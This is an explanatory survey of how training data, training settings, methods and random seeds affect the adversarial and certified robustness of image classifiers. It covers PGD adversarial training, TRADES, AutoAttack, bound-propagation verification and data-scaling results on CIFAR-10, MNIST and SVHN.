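# How training data, training settings and random seeds affect adversarial and certified robustness

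## How robustness is trained, attacked and certified

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Most neural networks that classify images are poor at this. An attacker who can see a network's weights can usually compute a change that is too faint for a person to notice but turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Some researchers train networks to be harder to fool in this way. Others try to prove that no small change to a given input can alter the network's answer, a guarantee called certified robustness.

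Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, is a poor indicator of adversarial or certified robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran one fixed set of attacks on about fifty published networks. Three of the networks for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) had clean accuracies of 87.14%, 87.03% and 87.11%, but their accuracies under attack were 44.04%, 49.25% and 54.92%, respectively.

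The gap can be much wider when robustness is measured by proofs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, changing only the seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Clean accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The share of test digits with a proof of stability averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by as much as 83 points.

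Two networks can have the same standard accuracy but differ enormously in robustness, the measure that matters for security. The difference could come from the training data, the settings, the training method or chance. Because attacks and proofs measure different things, it helps to know exactly what the robustness numbers mean before weighing these explanations.

### The allowed change

Every robustness score depends on a threat model, the rule for which changes count. The threat model normally includes every valid image within a distance ε, called the radius, of the original. The norm determines how that distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

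Papers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of the original levels. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change at once. A common ℓ2 radius for the same images is 0.5, which lets one value change by half its full range if all the others stay fixed. That change exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, while changing every value by 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 and exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Because each limit allows changes that the other forbids, scores under different norms aren't directly comparable.

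Scores measured at different radii aren't comparable either. Le and Cao's figure of 54.3% was measured at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, less than two levels out of 255, while Croce and Hein tested most of the MNIST networks in their evaluation at a radius of 0.3. Le and Cao's networks also had only ordinary training, with nothing to encourage robustness, so their result may not apply to networks trained to be robust.

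### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss within the radius:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

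Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change made to the image, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging permitted change. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights for which even that change does little harm. Training a model this way is called adversarial training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

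1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the allowed range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the pulling back:

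x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) )

For CIFAR-10, the attack used seven steps of 2 levels each within a radius of 8 levels. The allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a pixel value that starts near one edge can almost reach the other. The network then takes one normal weight update on the altered images, and the process repeats with the next batch. The extra gradient computations typically make this more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

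Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD's rough search is good enough by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This is decent evidence about what gradient searches find, but it would not reveal a rare high-loss point that such searches miss.

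The main variant of adversarial training is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. A network's error under the worst permitted change is the sum of its ordinary error and its boundary error, which is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where the answer flips. TRADES gives each part its own term. In the compact notation of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), with the inner search written out, the loss is

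CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's predicted probabilities on the altered image x′ are from those on the original. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the weight of the KL term. The search for x′ starts from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at x′ = x the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient gives no direction to search in.

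β matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, with one architecture and the same schedule throughout, Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. A comparison between two networks that ignores this number may be comparing two points on one trade-off.

The same paper gives a toy example in which such a trade-off is inevitable. A line is divided into segments of length ε, and the correct label alternates from one segment to the next. An attacker can always fool a classifier that labels every point correctly, because every point is within ε of a label change. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse. The example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not how closely real photographs resemble this case.

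### What an attack measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, which proves that the network is not robust on that input. But an attack may fail only because it is weak, so robust accuracy is an upper estimate of true robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower that estimate.

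In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the same network's accuracy fell from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Even a long search can miss a change that fools the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from ten random starts. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

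Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take some of the guesswork out of this. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a network gets credit for an input only if it survives all four:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and maximizes cross-entropy;
- the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
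- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes random changes while watching the network's scores.

The attacks are varied because a gradient-based attack can fail even when a network isn't robust. If a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stalls. The network then looks robust only because the attack has no usable gradient. One CIFAR-10 defense in the evaluation kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% against the version with the other loss.

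Across 49 networks (not counting defenses that add randomness when they run), AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. In 13 cases the drop was more than 10 points, which is larger than many of the gains that papers report. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison between networks that faced different attacks. AutoAttack has become the standard test, but its scores aren't definitive either. The RobustBench leaderboard, as described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), lists each defense's AutoAttack score beside its best known accuracy.

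### What a proof measures

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no change within the radius alters the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof has been found. It is a lower bound on true robustness, because the network may also be stable at inputs where the proof failed.

The simplest way to get a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a box of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. A toy case shows both how it works and how it falls short. Take two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, so that x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4. A linear layer computes

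a = 2x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ − 2x₂

IBP tracks the centre and half-width of each range. The centres go through the layer as usual and come out as 0.7 for a and −0.1 for b. The half-widths go through using the absolute value of each weight, which gives 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 for a and also 0.3 for b. So a lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and b between −0.4 and 0.2. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so the range of a stays the same and the range of b becomes 0 to 0.2.

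Suppose the correct class leads its rival by a − b. The smallest lead the box allows is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is positive, so the rival cannot win and the input is certified. If the lead is a − 3b instead, the box allows 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the proof fails even though the network is stable. The value of b reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.2, and at that point a is 1.0. The true minimum of the lead is 0.4. IBP does not account for a and b depending on the same inputs, and the resulting error accumulates over many layers.

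IBP is fast, though. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it can be used inside training. This approach, called certified training, minimizes a computed bound on the worst-case loss so that the finished network is easier to verify. Individual methods differ mainly in how they mix this bound with the clean loss or the loss under attack. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that certified training works with an overestimate of the worst case, whereas adversarial training works with an underestimate.

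The failed proof for a − 3b can be repaired by splitting the problem according to the sign of b before the ReLU. If b is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the lead is a, which is at least 0.4. If b is positive, the lead is 2x₁ − x₂ − 3(x₁ − 2x₂) = −x₁ + 5x₂, which is at least −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4. The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the proof for this input. Branch and bound applies the same method on a large scale. It computes bounds and, where they fail, splits the problem and tries again. Given unlimited time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every input, and a verifier that can do this is called complete.

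Splitting can be slow because each split can double the number of cases, and even the smallest network in Gowal and colleagues' experiments had about 8,300 hidden units. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, placed first in the field's annual contest in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It replaces the boxes with tighter linear bounds, adjusts those bounds by gradient ascent, and includes the constraint from each split when computing them.

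In the competition, each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a timeout. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, running out of time earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

Certified accuracy counts only successful proofs, so it doesn't distinguish inputs with a known attack from inputs on which the solver ran out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per input, then tried a less computationally demanding method, and counted the remaining inputs as attackable. For one small MNIST network at radius 0.3, this affected 58 of 10,000 inputs, too few to matter. The ambiguity can matter more when comparing seeds. Le and Cao allowed five minutes per input and counted successful proofs, so an unlucky seed may have produced a network that is easy to fool, or one that is merely hard to analyse.

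A smaller concern about the proofs is that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while actual networks compute with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe how whether a borderline case counts as a counterexample can depend on the software that evaluates it. This hardly matters for most inputs.

Gowal and colleagues' results on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 (converted here from error rates to accuracies) show how much the two kinds of measurement can differ.

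| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 72.28% | no useful bound in time |
| Adversarial | 99.41% | 98.66% | no useful bound in time |
| IBP | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |

The true robust accuracy of the IBP network is known to within 0.12 points. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. Ranking the two networks by certified accuracy therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by PGD accuracy. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call robustness and certifiability logically independent. A simple linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its decision boundary may still be so close to the inputs that the certificates are worthless.

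Two other routes to a certificate avoid the search entirely. A Lipschitz network has a known limit L on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. For the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius at an input is

(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. With L = 1, a lead of about 0.71 is enough to certify the radius of 0.5 mentioned earlier. Certification takes a single run of the network. Ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but multiplying the constants of their layers gives such a large estimate of L that the certified radius is almost zero. The designer therefore has to limit each layer's constant from the start and then train for large leads.

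Randomized smoothing works with any network architecture. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the majority vote. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The certified radius grows with the size of that majority. Because the vote is based on a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and raising that probability requires more noisy copies. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the network alone.

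### Settings, seeds and four possible causes

A network's configuration is everything its developers chose deliberately: the training data and any alterations to them, the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the schedule. For robust training, Kaulen and colleagues tune the learning rate and the epochs at which it drops, the optimizer, the strength of two kinds of regularization, and the number of epochs over which the radius grows to its full size. They also tune the training radius itself (which can usefully exceed the test radius), the number and size of the PGD steps, and the weights that balance the losses. When training starts from an existing network, as in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the configuration also includes the choice of that network and its earlier training data.

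The random seed fixes the initial weights, the order in which images arrive, their random crops, flips or rotations, and the random starting points of the attacks during adversarial training. Two runs with the same configuration but different seeds end up with different weights and different scores. The standard deviation of scores across seeds is called the seed standard deviation. A difference in scores between two configurations is hard to interpret without comparing it to the seed standard deviation.

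Differences in robustness like those among the three CIFAR-10 networks at the start have four possible explanations. The first is the amount or kind of training data; the network at 54.92% did come from work on pre-training, in which a network first learns from other data. The second is that ordinary settings, such as the schedule or the value of β, may account for most of the gap. The third is better training methods, which is the explanation to expect from a paper proposing a method. The fourth is that the gap may be partly chance, since each of the three scores comes from a single trained network. These causes can also interact. For example, extra data may help under one method and do little under another, in which case there is no single answer to which cause matters most.

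## The view that the amount of training data sets the limit

Adversarial training often works on a network's training images but fails on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD. Under attack, it classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the shortfall was in robustness rather than ordinary generalization.

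Too little training data usually shows up as a wide gap between training and test scores. According to the view that data sets the limit, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for a network to learn to recognize a frog, but not enough for it to learn to do so under attack. If that is right, better losses and schedules can bring only limited gains until the training set grows.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

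Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap exists in a simple setting. The two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The noise in any one coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal, but all the coordinates together easily identify the class.

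Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ is 6. A learner sees a single example x with label y, sets its weights to w = yx, and classifies new inputs by the sign of their dot product with w. If a positive score means a correct answer, new examples score about 10,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so fewer than one in a hundred is misclassified.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε = 0.25 does best by pushing each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is large, about 48,500, because w consists mostly of noise. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 12,100, which is more than the average score, so most examples are misclassified.

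Averaging 36 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 6 to 1. The average score is still 10,000, but the same attack now removes only about 2,900 points, so the classifier remains accurate under attack. In general, the number of examples needed for robustness in this model is proportional to ε²√d, while one example is enough for clean accuracy.

Other learning methods can't do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning method, linear or not, has an expected robust error of almost one half if it sees fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ is so uncertain that every entry is smaller than ε. The attacker can then shift the two classes by that estimate in opposite directions so that they coincide, and no learner that has seen only those examples can tell them apart.

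But the gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model from the same paper, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images, was more like the first model, in that clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

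### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is only about 55. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap could be larger. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a case where it is exponential. For every training-set size n, they describe a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a trivial learner reaches 100% clean accuracy, yet every learner averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

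The construction goes as follows.

1. Set the dimension to d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7, where the brackets mean rounding up.
2. Draw each of the first d − 1 coordinates at random as +1 or −1, which picks a corner of a hypercube.
3. Fix a rule φ that assigns +1 or −1 to every corner. Each possible rule defines one problem in the family, and there are 2^(2^(d−1)) of them.
4. Set the last coordinate to δ · φ(corner), where δ is tiny, and let the label be its sign.

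A learner can classify every unaltered example correctly by reading only the last coordinate. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of size δ, leaving only the corner to indicate the label. A classifier that already knows φ can still round the other coordinates to find the corner and look up its label, because no change of length below 1 makes a point round to a different corner.

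The learner therefore has to learn φ from n examples, and φ can be any rule at all. Seeing the label of one corner gives no information about another, so on an unseen corner the learner is right half the time. The training set covers at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners. Even if the learner is always right on those, its average robust error is at least

½ · (1 − n / 2^(d−1)) = ½ − n / 2^d

For n = 1,000 training examples, log₂ n is just under 10, so d is 17 and the hypercube has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 corners. The training set covers at most 1.5% of them, so the robust error is at least ½ − 1,000/131,072, or 49.2%. Reducing it to 10% would take more than 52,000 examples, and each extra coordinate would double that number.

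Prach and Lampert also proved that enough training data can, in principle, make a classifier robust. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. The learner only has to copy the label of the nearest training example. Points from different classes must be at least 2δ apart, and with so many examples nearly every test point has a neighbour of its own class within δ. Moving the test point by δ/2 therefore can't bring an example of another class closer than that neighbour. The result has no practical use for CIFAR-10 at δ = 8/255, where the formula gives a number of images with more than 4,600 digits.

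The lower bound is an extreme worst case, because a rule that labels the corners of a hypercube at random has no structure for a learner to find. Photographs of frogs, by contrast, have a lot in common. The theorem shows that enough data to learn an accurate classifier can be too little to learn a robust one, even when a robust one exists. People's ability to recognize slightly altered photographs therefore doesn't imply that networks can learn to do the same from the images they use to learn accurate classifiers. Experiments are needed to determine whether real images resemble the hypercube at all.

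### What happens with fewer images

Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made the number of passes through the training set inversely proportional to its size, so every network got the same total computation. Otherwise, networks trained on fewer images would also have received fewer weight updates, and it would have been impossible to separate the two effects.

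They measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires the correct class to lead by about 0.2. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points. Extra computation on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the benefit tapered off. With long enough training, a convolutional network and a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose design does not account for which pixels are neighbours, reached very similar scores. In ordinary image classification, the convolutional network would normally score much higher.

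Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance. That conclusion is reasonable for the factors they varied, but they tuned only the peak learning rate in these networks, so their experiments can't show whether data matters more than the many settings they didn't vary.

Across the three datasets, certified accuracy seems to follow an S-shaped curve as the number of training images grows. With very few CIFAR-100 images, it stays near the level of guessing. In the middle it rises by a roughly constant amount per doubling, and on MNIST it flattens as it nears 100%. The gain of 5 points per doubling describes the middle of one such curve. Extending it from the roughly 62% certified accuracy that their convolutional network reached on all of CIFAR-10 would give 90% at about 2.4 million images, but that estimate is probably too low. When Prach and Lampert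 added generated images to the original 50,000, the gains for Lipschitz networks of fixed size eventually shrank.

They tentatively explain the straight middle section by supposing that a network's answer on a test image depends on only a few of the most similar training images. The chance that the nth training image is among those few is then roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum of 1/n grows like the logarithm of n. Distances between neighbouring CIFAR-10 images shrink at about the rate this predicts, which is very slow. By the same estimate, bringing a typical test image's nearest neighbour to within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images, more than a network that relied only on close matches could ever be trained on.

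### Useful directions that are too small to trust

The hypercube problem is hard because the easiest clue is also the easiest to erase. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis to check whether CIFAR-10 contains clues like this. The method describes the images using 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each one. They kept some directions, deleted the others, converted the results back into images and trained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz network on them.

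| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy on training images, Lipschitz network | Certified accuracy on test images, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

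Directions 513 to 3,072 hold only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only these directions reaches 85% clean accuracy. The Lipschitz network can't certify even its own training images from these directions, because the differences between classes are too small compared with the radius. Even the last 1,024 directions, with 0.02% of the variance, are enough for 39% clean accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

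The bottom row of the table matches the theorem most closely. It combines large directions that generalize poorly with small ones that generalize well, and leaves out everything in between. An ordinary network still classifies these images well, but certified test accuracy drops to 35%. So CIFAR-10 contains accurate clues that a robust classifier can't use, which makes its task harder. This test can't show how many more images would make up for the loss.

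Prach and Lampert give evidence against the objection that Lipschitz networks do badly because their layers are so restricted. Without data augmentation, a Lipschitz MLP learned the CIFAR-10 training set so thoroughly that almost every training image had a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius, but it did much worse on test images. The network clearly had enough capacity to fit the data it was given, though a much larger training set might well need a larger network.

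They also built one architecture that could do well at either task, depending on a single number t in the loss:

CrossEntropy( Softmax( s / (std(s) + t) − y ), y )

Here s is the list of class scores, std(s) is their standard deviation, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With t = 0, the loss divides the scores by their standard deviation, so widening all the gaps between them does not lower the loss. With t = 0.1, wider gaps do lower the loss, and a certificate requires wider gaps. No value of t gave both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy. Training with t = 0 gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy, while t = 0.1 gave 76.8% and 61.7%.

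This answers the objection about architecture, but it is also evidence against a strong version of the data view, because certified accuracy rose from zero to a competitive score with the same training set. The amount of data may limit how robust a network can become, but whether the network gets close to that limit depends on the loss.

More recent Lipschitz networks also seem short of data. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes models whose clean accuracy kept rising as they grew while their certified accuracy fell. The paper attributes this to small datasets and addresses it with generated images.

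### Extra images without labels

If the amount of data sets the limit, adding images should improve robustness, and in 2019 several groups tried this at scale. Labelling images by hand is expensive, so they asked whether the extra images needed correct labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gave a reason to think they did not. It splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. Stability means that the model's prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly, so a learner can check it without the correct label.

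Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, robustness requires no more labels than ordinary accuracy, and the additional data it requires can all be unlabelled. A learner first builds a rough classifier from a few labelled examples, then uses it to label many new ones and averages those newly labelled examples. The rough classifier makes many mistakes, but as long as it is right clearly more often than wrong, the average still points towards the true centre and the noise cancels out.

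Their practical version, robust self-training, has the same steps. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used it to predict labels, called pseudo-labels, for 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They chose these images with a classifier that had an eleventh class for anything that didn't belong in CIFAR-10. Then they ran TRADES on the original and new images together.

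With half a million extra images, Carmon and colleagues' network reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%, and three repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points either way. With randomized smoothing, the extra images also raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. When they trained on the same images without any robust loss, however, the network had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. More data therefore improves robustness only when the training method is also designed to produce it.

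SVHN's large extra training set comes with true labels, so experimenters could hide them and test directly how much the labels mattered.

| SVHN training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) found that nearly all of the gain from extra CIFAR-10 data came from the images rather than their labels. Training on 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images gave 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 55.5% when every image had its true label and 32.5% with the labelled images alone. The extra images helped even when nearly half of their pseudo-labels were wrong.

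The results so far strongly support the data view, but those from Uesato and colleagues' larger experiments are less clear. They added images from the same web collection to all of CIFAR-10 and tested the trained models with a stronger attack, again at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Network depth | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers | None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 52.58% |
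| 34 layers | 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| 34 layers | 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| 34 layers | 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |
| 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.46% | 56.30% |

Uesato and colleagues' main result was the rise from 52.58% to 56.30%. With the network held at 34 layers, though, 200,000 extra images added only 0.77 points, and most of the improvement appeared when the network became deeper. The researchers noticed that the smaller network's robust accuracy was low even on the enlarged training set, which suggests that it couldn't fit the data. They didn't report a 106-layer network without extra data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement depth would have produced alone and how much required both changes.

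In the row for 500,000 images, the additional data made the network less accurate on both measures. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of images that didn't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. That seems likely, because more data helped when others chose the images more carefully. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. In the same paper, just repeating Carmon and colleagues' selection of 500,000 images with a different classifier raised robust accuracy by 0.71 points over their original set.

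Adding more images brought diminishing returns in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, where the first 100,000 gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, although they warn that tuning difficulties make the trend hard to judge. Later work has mostly replaced scraped photographs with images from diffusion models, which can generate millions of new examples in the style of CIFAR-10.

### When more data doesn't help

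In some simple models, extra data does harm even when it comes from the right source. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied a Gaussian problem in which the robust learner gives each coordinate a weight of fixed size and chooses only its sign. The learner averages the signal in the training data, moves the average towards zero by ε to allow for the attacker, and uses the sign of the result.

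Suppose the true signal is 1 and ε is 1.2. With few examples, the average fluctuates widely and often exceeds 1.2, so the weight gets the correct sign by luck. As the number of examples grows, the average settles near 1, subtracting ε leaves about −0.2, and the weight reliably gets the wrong sign. If ε is slightly smaller than the signal, the loss first falls as data accumulates, then rises for a while, then falls permanently. If ε is much smaller, more data always helps.

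This is a weak objection to the data view. Min and colleagues measured loss on unaltered inputs, not robust accuracy. In the Gaussian model, the damage is permanent only when the attacker can erase the signal completely, and then no robust classifier could succeed. Attacks on photographs at the usual radii don't erase the signal, since people can still tell what is in them.

Recent learning theory seems to show that robustness needs no additional data. These results concern classes of classifiers, whose richness is measured by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class's members can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that the number of examples that guarantees a low robust error for any data distribution is the same as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This number grows in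 proportion to the VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. The best previous bound could be exponentially larger.

The hypercube example still holds. A class containing only the classifier that reads the last coordinate is enough for clean accuracy there. A class that contains a robust classifier for every possible φ must be able to label all 65,536 corners in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 65,536. The robust learner needs more data because it has to search a far richer class. In the Gaussian example, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about d, and both one example and √d examples are well below that. The new bound has to cover the worst distribution, while Schmidt and colleagues compared the two tasks on one particular distribution. So the theory doesn't establish that robustness requires more data in general. It also leaves open how much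 more data robustness requires for photographs, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorems.

The number of samples needed also depends on how many of an attacker's possible changes the model must withstand. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which protecting against most changes, instead of all of them, reduces that number to the level needed for ordinary training. This weaker protection could be useful where errors are accidental, but a determined attacker will look for the exceptions, and a certificate has to rule them out.

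Finally, a learner can fail with any amount of data if it uses the data badly. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains many robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their votes. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, used a similar method and proved that repeated training is sometimes unavoidable. For some problems, a learner that runs robust training too few times has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20%, however many examples it has. The number of runs required can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes related problems in which the samples are enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm that relies on statistical averages of the data can find it. Collecting more images would not remove that difficulty.

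## The view that the kind and preparation of data matter most

Preparing the same training images differently can greatly change a network's robustness. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used TRADES to train a network on the 50,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 42.27% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A network of the same design trained on the same images reached 53.66% when they randomly shifted each image by a few pixels before every use.

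On this view, what a network can learn depends less on the number of training images than on how varied they are, how closely they resemble the test images and whether their labels are right. The strongest evidence comes from images produced by a generative model that learned from CIFAR-10's original 50,000 training images. Training on these generated images led to one of the largest gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside photographs.

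### Crops, patches and weight averaging

Data augmentation changes training images at random in ways that should leave their labels valid. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 flips images left to right, pads them by 4 pixels on each side and crops a random window of the original size. Stronger schemes include Cutout, which blanks out a patch; CutMix, which replaces a patch with part of another image; and MixUp, which blends two whole images. All three help ordinary training, but researchers who tried them in adversarial training had found no improvement over flips and crops.

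Rebuffi and colleagues got a benefit by adding weight averaging. This method keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after each update:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The copy is then used for testing. With τ = 0.999, it is roughly an average over the last 1,000 updates, or about ten passes through the training set at the batch size used. The results below are for a 28-layer network under AutoAttack plus one further attack.

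| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | Robust accuracy with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

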